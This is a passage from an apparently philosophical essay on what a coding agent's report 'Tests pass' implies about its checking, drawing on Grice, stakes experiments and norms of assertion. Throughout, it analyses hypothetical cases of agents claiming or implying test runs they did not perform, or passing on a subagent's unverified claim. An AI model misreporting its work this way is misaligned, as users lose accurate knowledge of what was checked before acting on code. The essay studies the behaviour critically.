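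In the first experiment, 97 people rated how far they agreed that Elaine knew (or didn't know) she was making the vaccine correctly. Their ratings did not change with the stakes, and the other five stories gave the same result. In the second, another 109 people said how many times she needed to consult the checklist before she knew, or how many times she could consult it and still not know. They generally asked for more checks as the stakes rose, though in the vaccine story the number levelled off once 15 lives were at risk. Participants who answered the first form of the question could write "0", meaning that the person knew without checking, and fewer of them did so when the stakes were high.

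Francis and colleagues offer a tentative reply to Buckwalter and Schaffer. Their participants could also answer that the person would "never" know, and the instruction for that answer didn't contain "has to" or "need". "Never" became more common as the stakes rose in one of three experiments, but the other two did not show this clearly, so the reply is not strong. For *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter and colleagues put both kinds of question to 17 populations and found the same split. Stakes had an effect when participants were asked how much evidence someone needed, but not when the story fixed the evidence.

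Rose and colleagues' result doesn't settle how stakes affect the use of "know". *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) describes experiments by Dinges and Zakkou in which participants imagined saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and could then take it back. Of those who heard nothing new, 9.8% did so, compared with 48% of those who learned that a lot depended on the deposit. A story about typos gave lower figures, 5.9% and 24%. Shurakov repeated the bank experiment with 600 people and found the effect again, including when the claim was about what somebody else knew. Some participants may have withdrawn the claim because they no longer wanted anyone to rely on it. That would still matter for task reports, because a user may learn how much depends on a repair only after the agent has written "Tests pass" and stopped work.

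None of these experiments asked whether a speaker should have asserted something. Peter may have to proofread five times before he hands the paper in, but perhaps only twice before he tells a friend that it has no typos. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* gives a reason to keep such questions apart when it quotes Richard Feldman's view that whether to gather more evidence is a moral or prudential question, separate from whether a belief is justified. On this view, an agent that skips a five-minute run on payment code could have a justified belief and still have done its job badly.

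In a task report, it is harder to separate the evidence needed to make a claim from the evidence needed to act on it. The user reads "Tests pass" to decide what to do with the code, and the report gives her a reason not to run the tests herself. If the stakes determine how much checking someone should do before releasing the code, and she is leaving that checking to the agent, the stakes also affect what the agent should have done before it wrote the report.

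### A numerical illustration

To illustrate, suppose evidence is adequate when the chance of an error, multiplied by the minutes the user would lose to it, is less than the minutes the user would lose to a further check. This rule is not Grice's own. In the table, the agent has read the code and may or may not run the tests.

| Agent's confidence | Cost of an error | Cost of a test run | Expected loss without a run | Is reading adequate? |
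|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 95% | 1,000 | 5 | 50 | No |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 95% | 1,000 | 180 | 50 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in how much time an error would waste. In both, the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong, and running the tests takes five minutes. If an error would waste 10 minutes, the expected loss from skipping the run is half a minute, much less than the run takes. If an error would waste 1,000 minutes, the expected loss is 50 minutes. The expected loss equals the length of the run when an error would waste 100 minutes. Above that, a user who knows these figures and may presume that the agent's evidence was adequate can infer from "Tests pass" that the agent ran the tests.

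The third row shows why high stakes do not always require a run. An agent that is 99.9% sure after reading three simple lines can skip the run, even in a payment system, provided its confidence is accurate. If agents that claim to be 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, the changeover falls from 100 minutes to 25, and many of the runs they skip would have been worth doing.

The fourth row exposes a weakness in the rule. The tests now take three hours, which outweighs the expected loss from skipping them, so the rule counts the reading as adequate. Yet the agent is as likely to be wrong as it was in the second row, and the length of the test run gives the user no more reason to believe that the tests pass. She needs to know about the 5% chance that the agent is wrong, because she might want to delay the release or warn her colleagues. The agent can reasonably skip the run, but it should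 then write "The tests should pass; I haven't run them."

The rule also gives absurd results when errors do little harm. If a mistake would waste four minutes and a check takes five, no further check is ever worth making, so the agent could write "Tests pass" with no evidence. Any sensible version needs a minimum, such as enough evidence to make the claim reasonable to believe. The stakes can raise the standard above that minimum but not lower it below. Goldberg's view probably needs a similar minimum, since two people who don't care whether a claim is true may expect almost nothing of each other.

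### When the agent and the user estimate the stakes differently

So far the agent and the user have both known how large a loss an error would cause. Now suppose the agent thinks the code is a small internal script and puts the loss at 10 minutes, while the user knows that payroll depends on it and would put the loss at 1,000. The agent reads the code, is 95% sure the tests would pass, and writes "Tests pass" without running them. The user presumes that the agent's evidence is good enough for her purpose and releases the code. They have accepted an expected loss of 50 minutes to save a five-minute run, though each acted sensibly by their own estimate.

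Goldberg's standard depends on *mutual* beliefs, and the agent and user have none about the payroll. If the agent's estimate of the stakes sets the standard, the user bears a risk she wasn't told about, and if hers does, the agent has fallen short of a standard it couldn't have known. It seems fairer to ask what each could have been expected to find out. An agent that has opened a folder called "payroll" can hardly claim it didn't know about the payroll. A user who pasted in a single function without explanation has less reason to complain about the standard of evidence, although the report may still have misled her.

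An agent that underestimates the stakes in this way loses 45 minutes on average, the expected 50 less the five it saved by skipping the tests. If it runs the tests when an error would waste only 10 minutes, it loses just four and a half. So it should often run them when it isn't sure what the code is for. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an error would waste 1,000 minutes, and that otherwise an error would waste 10. Skipping the tests would then lose it an average of 5.45 minutes, just more than the five they take to run.

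The agent can avoid much of the problem by giving its evidence. "I read the function but haven't run the tests" lets the user apply her own estimate of the stakes, even if she never told the agent what it was. It also helps later readers. A developer may find the throwaway script six months later and build it into something important. "Tests pass" would mislead him if he assumed the testing met his own project's standard, but a description of the check would still be accurate.

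### Agreeing on the standard in advance

Software teams often settle what "done" means before anyone starts work. The Scrum Guide, Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland's short manual for a popular way of organising such teams, calls this agreement the Definition of Done. It formally describes the state a piece of work must reach to meet the product's quality measures. If the wider organisation has a standard, its teams must follow it as a minimum; otherwise, each team creates its own. Teams must not release work that falls short of the definition.

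A team's definition of "done" might require, for instance, that someone has run the full test suite on the final code and that a second person has reviewed the change. When a team member says "Done," colleagues who know the definition can infer that someone ran the tests. They don't need to estimate the stakes or examine the speaker's wording. This inference is safer than one from the general presumption of adequate evidence, because the team has named the check. A user can do the same with a coding agent by putting the definition in its standing instructions. If the agent then says "Done" without running the tests, its report is false, just as it would be if she had asked for the run in her request.

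A team that wants a report of "Done" to guarantee a check should write the check itself into the definition. In case C, where nobody has run anything, the code already meets "All tests pass" but not "The full suite has run on the final version, with no failures."

A fixed standard also has drawbacks. A team that runs a three-hour test suite after every change will run it even for spelling corrections unless it allows exceptions, and then someone has to judge the stakes again to decide whether an exception applies. And a convention supports an inference only between people or agents that share it. A subagent that never received the team's definition of "done" may use the word more loosely, and the main agent may repeat it to a user who takes it in the strict sense.

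### Relying on a subagent's word

In case D the main agent had only the subagent's word that the tests pass. Someone's word can be adequate evidence, but that depends on how reliable the source is, whether the source was in a position to find out, and how high the stakes are.

The illustrative rule applies here too. Suppose "all tests pass" has been true in 99 of every 100 messages from subagents of this kind, and running the suite takes five minutes. If an error would waste 10 minutes, the expected loss from relying on the message is a tenth of a minute, so running the suite isn't worth the time. If an error would waste 1,000 minutes, the expected loss is 10 minutes, and the main agent should run the suite itself or get better evidence that the subagent ran it.

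Evidence that was adequate for a subagent can become inadequate when the main agent passes the claim on. For example, a subagent asked to tidy the layout of a receipt might read its few lines of code, judge that a mistake would be trivial, and report that the tests pass. If the main agent then merges those lines into the payment system and repeats the claim to the user, much more depends on whether it is true.

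Asking the subagent "Are you sure?" would not help much, since an agent that has only read the code can sincerely answer yes. It is better to ask for the test output, or at least for the command it ran, the number of tests, and whether it edited anything afterwards. A second subagent reading the same code adds some support, but less than it appears to if both are likely to misread the same line.

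A report does not always need to name its source. An unsourced "Tests pass" can be acceptable when the main agent has good reason to trust the subagent's message and either little depends on the result or the user set up the subagents herself and expects the main agent to rely on them. Naming the source of every second-hand claim would fill reports with unnecessary detail. The main agent has the strongest reason to name the subagent when it has not seen the test output and the user would act differently if she knew that, for example by running the suite herself or asking which version of the code the subagent had tested.

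"The subagent reports that the tests pass" is a weaker claim than "Tests pass", and the main agent has excellent evidence for it in the subagent's message. But naming the source does not improve the evidence about the code. If the user asked the main agent to make sure that the tests pass before a payment release, and it has only a subagent's unsupported statement, attributing the claim makes its report accurate, but the agent still hasn't done what the user asked.

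## The view that an AI report licenses no inference about checking

On the most sceptical of the five views, a user who reads "Tests pass" from a coding agent should not infer that the agent checked, just as nobody infers from a dishwasher's "Clean" display that the machine inspected the plates. The display appears when a timer runs out, even if the plates are still dirty. Wording, requests and stakes help a hearer work out what a cooperative speaker must have meant, but if the agent isn't a cooperative speaker, that reasoning doesn't apply.

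Grice's definition of implicature requires a presumption that the speaker is cooperating, so a sceptic can deny the implicature by rejecting that presumption. Some sceptics reject it because they think language models cannot assert anything. Others accept that models may assert things, but think the presumption is cancelled by product warnings that the model can make mistakes.

### Cooperation and respect

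The argument closest to Grice is in Almotahari (2025), *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech that passes on knowledge in a particular way, by the speaker giving her word as part of a shared inquiry. His argument runs:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for her partner.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
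3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that the best cases of assertion do.
5. Only something that can be a cooperative speaker has that ability.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Respect here means taking something into account, not admiring it, much as a boxer respects his opponent's left hook. If a user wants to know whether a repair works, a speaker with discursive respect will try to tell her correctly.

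Almotahari supports step 2 indirectly, by asking what people owe to chatbots. He argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives respect ought to return it, or else he is mooching. If you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help and walk away when he says yes, you have treated him badly. But you can close the browser tab while a chatbot is mid-sentence, because you owe it nothing. If it had discursive respect for you, you would owe it respect in return, so he concludes that it has none.

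Nobody expects very young children's speech to generate normal conversational implicatures, and he takes this as a sign that the Cooperative Principle is not in force. When a three-year-old announces that all his toys are away, his mother goes and looks. She doesn't reason that he would have said "should be" if he hadn't checked. A user who treated coding agents the same way would run the tests and stop asking why the agent wrote "Tests pass" rather than "Tests should pass".

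The argument from what we owe is less persuasive than it seems, at least for this purpose. Almotahari himself suggests that language models are not owed respect because disrespect cannot harm them. But an agent might give great weight to the user's goal and still be incapable of being harmed. The user could then close the tab without wronging anyone and still rely on the agent's choice of words. Almotahari would answer that this disposition isn't discursive respect, which must also create a duty to return it. Perhaps so, but the user needs the agent's report to depend on what it did and on what she wanted to know, whether or not she owes the agent anything.

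Almotahari's conclusion is narrower than the sceptic's. He accepts that people may gain knowledge from language models, as they do from a reliable clock, and that they can learn even from an uncooperative person if they have independent evidence that what the person says is reliable. He denies only that people gain knowledge from a model by taking its word.

### Accountability

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They set two requirements for being able to assert. An entity must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which roughly means that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think that such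 a model still fails the second.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives three conditions for sanctioning a speaker: others track the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn grant that chatbots meet the first condition and that some may meet the second, because human ratings shape them during training. They deny that current chatbots meet the third, which would probably require a system to be conscious or to care about something. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Although it responds to complaints, it seems implausible that it asserts anything or that anyone can sanction it.

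This does distinguish a coding agent from a human contractor. A contractor who writes "Tests pass" without running them may lose a client, so the client has a reason to trust him that doesn't apply to the agent. But the thermometer example also supports the opposing view. If the button works, the thermometer becomes more accurate, and anyone who knows this has reason to rely on it more, even though it doesn't suffer from its mistakes.

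Williams and Bayne defend a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. They find several reasons to take the idea seriously. Chatbots are arguably meant, in part, to be informative. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and they will often explain, defend or retract a claim when someone challenges it. The objections are that chatbots do not understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, cannot keep track of what their hearers think, and stand in the wrong relation to the norms of assertion.

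Williams and Bayne answer that these capacities come in degrees. When a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she has some of the capacities assertion requires and others only partly. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and think that current chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of strengths from a toddler's. They cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the experimenters shifted these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne claim only that this looks somewhat like belief, and they say that further evidence could change their verdict on current chatbots.

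A graded view of assertion doesn't by itself determine how much a reader may infer. A father who knows that his daughter's nursery had planned a trip can learn a good deal more from her saying "zoo!" than a stranger can. Some of the capacities on the list also matter more to the user than others. An agent that can explain its claim when asked helps her, because she can then find out that it only read the code. Whether it can form intentions about her beliefs makes little practical difference.

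Perhaps someone else asserts the report's contents through the agent. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. If a coding agent's developer were responsible for its reports in this way, the user could presume that the company had adequate evidence for them. Williams and Bayne object that a typical chatbot has no clear counterpart to the father. Nobody at the company decided to tell this user that her tests pass. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) agrees that proxy accounts leave a gap in responsibility. He argues that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either these machines do not speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

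The proxy account is more plausible when a person adopts the agent's words. If a developer copies "Tests pass" into a message to her colleagues, she has asserted it herself, and they may hold her to it. She needs adequate evidence, whatever the agent was doing when it produced the sentence.

### Indifference to the truth

Frankfurt's idea of a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true suggests a third reason for withholding the presumption. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The paper rejects the usual description of false outputs as "hallucinations", because lying and hallucinating both require some concern with the truth. It argues that developers design these models to give the impression of representing the world accurately, rather than to actually do so.

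The three authors distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. In the University of Arkansas talk *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains that soft bullshit is any utterance that someone or something produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about the speaker's aims. Only hard bullshit requires an intention, so a critic can call an agent's report soft bullshit without settling whether the agent has a mind.

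Indifference to truth is the important part for the sceptic. If the agent would write "Tests pass" whatever the state of the code, its words are no evidence about the code or about what it checked. A post about a related paper, *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, makes this point without attributing attitudes to models. It says they present the same practical problem as a bullshitter, because people talking to them can't rely on the ordinary cues that someone is tracking the truth.

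This is a strong argument, but it depends on how agents behave, which can't be inferred from how language models work in general. A chatbot answering from memory may have nothing to check its answer against, but a coding agent that runs a test suite receives the output, and what it writes next can depend on that output. Measurements are needed to establish whether agents do change their reports when tests fail, and whether they make weaker claims when they have run nothing.

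Philosophers also disagree about the label "bullshit". Almotahari thinks it may be too generous, since a human bullshitter at least understands how truth ought to govern what he says. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, doubts the value of Frankfurt-style critiques of ChatGPT in higher education, partly because the rhetoric undermines efforts to reduce harm. The label might also undermine efforts to reduce harm from task reports. A user who believes that everything an agent writes is bullshit has no reason to treat "I haven't run the tests" differently from "Tests pass", even though the first could save her from releasing broken code.

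### Misleading without asserting

Even if the sceptic is right that the agent asserts nothing, its task report can mislead a user by giving her a false belief about what the agent checked. A petrol gauge asserts nothing either, but if its needle sticks at half full, the driver may run out of petrol. The user could be misled even if the thesis in the title *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* were correct, because she reads English and will act on what the words mean to her.

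On this view, a user can still reason about a report the way a driver reasons about a gauge. The driver relies on her gauge because gauges like it have usually been right. Similarly, a user who reads "Tests pass" can judge how likely it is that the agent ran the suite, without presuming that the agent is cooperative, if she knows how often agents of this kind have run the suite before writing those words.

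Grice's reasoning lets a user interpret a phrase she has never read before. Suppose an agent writes, "The tests that matter pass." From a colleague, this would suggest to her that some other tests fail, because she would ask why a cooperative person would add "that matter". If she can treat the agent only as an instrument, she has to rely on a record of what its phrases have meant in the past, and she can infer very little from a new one.

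Language models learn from human writing, in which people use "the tests that matter" and "all the tests" for different situations. A model may still have learned this contrast even if it has no respect for its readers. That gives the user some reason to interpret an unfamiliar phrase as she would if a colleague had written it. The reason is weaker than it would be with a colleague, and later training could have removed the contrast.

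### Whether a product warning cancels the presumption

Companies often place a notice near a chatbot's replies, such as "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." A sceptic who thinks that agents do assert things can still argue that this notice puts the user on guard. Grice held that a speaker can cancel an implicature with an explicit clause, and that the context can cancel it too. Perhaps a single notice does both for every report.

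Suppose an agent reports, "Tests pass. I can make mistakes." The second sentence makes the reader less sure that the tests pass, but it doesn't suggest that nobody ran them. A careful engineer who had just watched the whole suite pass could say the same thing, because test suites have gaps and people misread output. To withdraw the suggestion that it ran the tests, the agent would have to say something like "Tests pass. I haven't run them."

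Suppose that one report in 20 is wrong, that half of all reports follow a full run on the finished code, and that all the errors fall in the other half. If the general notice gave the exact error rate, the user would know only that "Tests pass" has a 5% chance of being wrong. That chance would rise to 10% if she learned that the agent had run nothing, and fall to zero if she saw the output of a full run. The notice is the same in all these cases, so she can't use it to decide which reports to check.

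The sceptic might say that the company is using the notice to opt out of the Quality maxims altogether, rather than to cancel one implicature, much as a fortune teller might put up a sign reading "For entertainment only". Few companies could accept that reading, because they sell coding agents as tools for real work, and a report that followed no standard of evidence would be useless for it. The reading would also leave users no reason to believe honest disclosures such as "I could not run the tests", which appear beside the same notice and which users are plainly meant to believe.

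A company could achieve what the sceptic wants with a notice such as "Statements about tests are predictions unless test output appears below." If users saw it, this notice would cancel the suggestion that the agent had run the tests. A user who had read it and still took "Tests pass", without any output, as a record of a run would be mostly to blame for the mistake.

The ordinary notice does affect responsibility, because a user who has been told to check important information is careless if she releases payment code on the basis of a two-word report. But her carelessness doesn't make the report any less misleading, just as a shop with a sign reading "Please count your change" still ought to give the right change.

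### What developers tell the public to expect

Besides notices about mistakes, companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. The constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude not to create false impressions on purpose, even through technically true statements or selective framing. It also calls for calibrated confidence and lists honesty about what one did and didn't do among the standards of good professional work. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec set a default that models should not mislead users, either by deliberately saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

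Both companies therefore asked for more than true claims. The requirement of calibrated confidence is close to the adequate-evidence maxim, since an agent that sounds surer than its evidence allows violates both. The requirement to be honest about what one didn't do comes closest to a duty to disclose skipped checks. Under OpenAI's wording, an agent should mention that it skipped a test run if leaving this out would be deliberate and the fact would materially change the user's understanding, as it surely would before a payment release.

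The rules against creating false impressions cover only what a model does on purpose. An agent in case C that never considered what its reader would infer has not broken them, although it may have conveyed its confidence or described its work poorly.

Rules like these give users some reason to presume cooperation, because a company that publishes them invites people to expect the behaviour they describe. The company can't then comfortably claim that a line of small print removes that expectation. Still, the rules describe what a developer is aiming for, and agents may not follow them. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to have the agent show evidence instead of asserting success, which suggests that the company doesn't want them to rely on a bare assertion where evidence is easy to get.

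### Grice's maxims rewritten for AI systems

Some researchers have asked what the maxims should require of an AI system, whether or not it already follows them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the adequate-evidence maxim almost unchanged. In the rule against falsehood they write "(believed to be) false", and the brackets are useful because they take no position on whether AI systems have minds. They still class a chatbot's "It's raining" as a statement about the world and judge it by whether it is raining.

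Kasirzadeh and Gabriel let the meaning of "adequate" depend on the setting. They give the example of science, where no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when they have enough, partly by considering how serious a mistake would be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think conversational agents should be able to spell out such value judgements when needed. A coding agent could do so in one line: "I treated this as a low-risk change, so I read the code and did not run the suite."

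They also separate statements from commitments, which are valid only if the speaker honours them. An agent that ends its report with "I'll run the full suite next" has made a commitment. If its session closes when the message is sent, the agent can't honour that commitment, so it is invalid even if the code is sound.

Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, proposed a longer list at a time when most people used language models as chatbots. Under their version of Quality, a response should be factual and "supported by adequate evidence whenever possible", and should reflect what the speaker knows to be true. They add a maxim of Benevolence, which deals with harmful content, and a maxim of Transparency, under which a speaker should make clear any limits in its expertise, evidence, experience or context, and should recognise which actions it can and cannot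 perform.

"Whenever possible" softens Grice's rule. If the agent in case C could have run the suite in five minutes, adequate evidence was possible and the phrase doesn't excuse it. If it had no means of running anything, the softened rule allows it to give an opinion, but Transparency requires it to disclose the missing evidence. Grice would have had it say something weaker or nothing. Miehling and colleagues wanted disclosure for a practical reason: models rarely said "I don't know" because human raters had taught them not to. When Google was training its LaMDA model, raters often marked it down for saying "I don't know" when asked about its favourite island, even though a language model doesn't have one.

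More recently, Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, reads Grice's maxims of Quantity and Quality together as requiring that a claim's confidence and elaborateness match the speaker's evidence. This makes adequate evidence a matter of proportion rather than a yes-or-no question. Saying that "some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair" one kind of memory is proportionate. A sentence that begins "Without question" and lists everything that lack of sleep destroys is not, and its form misleads even if some of its content is right.

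Bakhshi tested the idea on 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The method counts rhetorical devices per sentence and compares them with markers of evidence and uncertainty. It distinguishes markers that tie a claim to some basis from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' texts as in the human texts, and the gap between rhetoric and grounding was larger than in either human group. Some of the extra hesitancy may have arisen because the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors, who wrote mostly for magazines and websites, were not.

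The principle suits task reports better than the measure does. Bakhshi's method uses only the text, and "Tests pass" contains no rhetorical devices to count, so it would score the same in cases A and C. To apply the principle, an auditor would have to compare the report's wording with the transcript.

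## What listeners expect a speaker to have behind an assertion

The five views disagree partly about two factual questions: what listeners assume a speaker has behind a claim, and whether coding agents behave in a way that makes it reasonable to expect the same of them. A user who wants to rely on "Tests pass" needs an answer to both. Reuter and Brössel, in *No Knowledge Required*, point out that how far we may trust assertions depends on the rule speakers follow. If the rule were to say whatever gets a laugh, we should believe very little. If speakers actually followed a rule of asserting only what they knew, we might believe them even against some contrary evidence.

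Philosophers have run experiments on listeners' expectations since 2013. They usually give people recruited online a short story about a speaker and her evidence, and ask whether she should make a certain claim. The results conflict mostly over claims that turn out to be false.

### Experiments that favour truth and knowledge

In *The test of truth*, Turri told 66 people in the United States about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember them all. She keeps a detailed inventory that she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Only 3% of participants said Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch when the inventory was right, compared with about 80% when it was wrong. Maria has the same evidence in both versions of the story, so the difference seems to come from whether the claim is true.

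Turri wondered whether his comprehension questions, which were all about truth, had steered people towards this answer. He gave the false version to 92 other people and first asked some of them whether it was reasonable for Maria to think she had the watch. Even in that group, 68% said she should not say so. The result also held when the person asking was a federal prosecutor instead of a curious neighbour.

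In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri varied what the speaker knew. In one of four stories, a customer asks Mallory, who manages a coffee shop, whether the coffee is from Colombia. In the version where Mallory knew it was, 94% of participants agreed that she should say it was from Colombia. In the version where she "doesn't know whether" it was, 4% agreed.

Someone who doesn't know whether the coffee is Colombian may also have no belief or evidence about it, so Turri ran the coffee story twice more. In one experiment Mallory believed that the coffee was Colombian, and in the other she had evidence that it was. On a six-point scale, her ratings averaged 2.53 with belief and 3.19 with evidence when she didn't know, and 5.50 and 5.69 when she did. Turri concludes that knowledge is the norm of assertion. But neither experiment gave Mallory both a belief and good evidence for it, and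 "has evidence" could mean weak evidence, such as having once seen a Colombian sack in the storeroom. The low rating for belief alone is more informative here because it suggests that people expect more from a speaker than sincerity.

### Experiments that favour good reasons

Kneer's *The norm of assertion* found that people were much more tolerant of false claims. In one of his stories, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years but has recently replaced it with a Mercedes, and Bob hasn't heard. His wife asks what kind of car Jill drives. Of the participants who read this version, 65% thought Bob should say she drives an American car. Of those asked instead whether it would be appropriate for him to say so, 90% thought it would. Only 14% thought he knew that she drives an American car.

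Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, used a similar story in three languages. The analysis covered 461 people, who answered whether Bob should say that Jill drives an American car. When the claim was false, 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese still said yes. Kneer concludes that a speaker needs good reasons for a claim, but that the claim needn't be true. He warns that small-scale societies may have quite different norms.

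### Should she say it, may she say it, is she to blame?

Turri's participants mostly rejected Maria's false claim, while Kneer's mostly accepted Bob's. Reuter and Brössel suspected that two features of the watch story explained the difference. The story mentions that Maria knows her inventory can be wrong, which might make her seem less justified, and the question asks what she "should" say rather than what she is permitted to say. They varied both features in a version given to 213 people, in which the inventory was an electronic database with a wrong entry for the Rolex. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

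| Question about Maria's false claim | She knows that the database can fail | The story doesn't mention this |
|---|---|---|
| Should she tell her guest that she has the watch? | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| Was she permitted to tell her guest? | 76.9% | 87.8% |

Changing one word in the question had a larger effect than anything in the story. One reason may be that "should" is ambiguous. Suppose you know that a walker's map wrongly shows the village to the left. If someone asks you whether he should turn left, you will probably say no, meaning that he won't reach the village, not that he would be breaking a rule. People who know that Maria's watch is missing may similarly say that she "should not" claim to have it, because she wants to tell her guest the truth and would fail.

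Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, tested this explanation by asking participants what they had meant. Most had been thinking of what would serve Maria's aims, not what she was obliged to do. The experimenters then changed the story, including its tenses, so that most people took the question to be about obligation. Participants' answers then overwhelmingly fitted a norm that doesn't require truth.

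Turri has evidence on the other side. In *The distinctive “should” of assertability*, participants rated an assertion for its truth, morality, rationality, etiquette and legality. Truth best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make the assertion, so they were probably not thinking of manners or the law. This is weaker evidence against Marsili and Wiegmann, because if Maria aims to tell the truth, a question about her aims is also a question about truth. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a reply to his critics, Turri reports a new experiment in which mentioning the inventory's fallibility made no difference, and he attributes Kneer's results to a design flaw. It therefore remains uncertain how much the inventory's fallibility matters.

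Supporters of the knowledge norm can again argue that participants approved of Bob's claim only because they excused him. This has some support, since Turri and Peter Blouw found that when someone breaks a rule blamelessly, about half of people deny that she broke it at all. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, reply that far more than half approve of claims like Bob's. They add that when Marsili and Wiegmann let participants answer that the speaker had broken a rule "inadvertently", almost nobody chose that answer. In another of Kneer's experiments, whether people thought the speaker was justified explained whether they approved of her claim, but whether they thought they could reproach her did not.

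Kneer and Marsili took part in the dispute they review, but their case against the excuse explanation seems good. If they are right, a user whose agent ran the full suite and reported "Tests pass" has no grounds to complain about the report when the result turns out to be a fluke. Turri's participants might say that the agent should not have made it. The two sides have much less to disagree about in the four cases, because every report there is true.

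### True claims with poor support

Augustine described this fault in a passage that Kneer and Marsili quote. He writes that a person who says what he believes is not lying, but is still "not without fault" if "he accounts an unknown thing for a known", even when the thing is true.

Kneer used a story set in an airport to test whether ordinary people agree. An elderly woman asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from. In one version, he finds the flight on the departures monitor, listed at gate 24. In the other, he can't find it, but has a hunch that it might be gate 24 and comes to believe that it will be. Either way, he tells her, "The flight to Paris leaves at gate 24." Among 149 Americans, 93% approved of the claim when Carlos had read it on the monitor and 16% when he had only a hunch. In the hunch version, 85% accepted that he believed what he said, so they were not treating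 him as a liar.

The three-country study repeated the airport story with 575 people. When Carlos had only a hunch, 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese approved of what he said, compared with at least 96% in each country when he had read the monitor. Changing the question from what he "should have said" to what was "appropriate" for him to say made no detectable difference.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that assertion requires only belief. A defender of this view could answer that speakers owe extra caution to a traveller looking for her gate, as they do to Mandelkern and Dorst's person with the urgent cheque. That would explain the disapproval without a general rule about evidence. But a user waiting to accept code is also about to act on what she is told, so the weaker standard would not much reduce the caution the agent owes her.

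In the airport story, readers never learn whether the flight leaves from gate 24, although Kneer and Marsili describe the unsupported claims in this research as true. Reuter and Brössel used stories in which the claim is clearly true. In one, Maria tells a friend that there is no 1990 Rolex Submariner in her safe, forgetting that she bought one and recently saw it there. When she opens the safe, she finds that a burglar has taken it, so her claim was true. Of the 43 people who read this, 26% said she was permitted to say it, 49% said she was not, and the rest chose "other" or "don't know". In a second story, Robert says that Jill is at a party, forgetting that she told him she wouldn't go. She has changed her mind and is there. Only 17% of 41 people thought his claim permissible.

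In the matching stories, where the speaker had good reasons but was wrong, 91% and 81% of participants approved. Participants therefore judged a true claim on bad grounds much more harshly than a false one on good grounds. Their verdict on the true claims was less decisive than in the airport story, however, since about a quarter wouldn't commit either way. Both speakers who made true claims also had evidence *against* what they said, which is worse than having too little evidence for it.

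A speaker can lose trust by making an unsupported claim, even if it is true. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give the example of a witness who confidently and correctly identifies a passenger in a car. Security footage shows that the passenger had his back to the witness the whole time, so the witness was guessing. A juror who learns this will probably trust the witness less on other points. The paper's experiments supported this prediction. Confident speakers who were right lost credibility if their evidence was weak, while those who were wrong did not lose credibility in this way if their evidence had been strong.

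A user who reads the transcript of case C is in a similar position to that juror. The tests do pass, but she has learned something about how the agent produces its reports, and she may apply it to its next report.

### Where the four histories fall

Case A is like Carlos reading the departures monitor, and nearly everyone accepts it.

Kneer also tested a version of the stopped-clock story, which case B resembles if the agent ran the tests before its last edit. June reads the right time from a stopped station clock. Only 38% of participants in one group said she knew the time, but 95% said she should tell a friend what the clock showed. Turri had earlier found support for the knowledge norm in similar stories. Kneer objects that Turri made people choose among four combined answers, such as that the speaker did not know something but should say it anyway, which sounds odd when the two parts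 are joined.

If Kneer is right, people don't mind that a speaker's evidence was out of date, as long as she couldn't have known. The agent could have known from its own record, so after a substantial edit it is more like the forgetful Maria than June.

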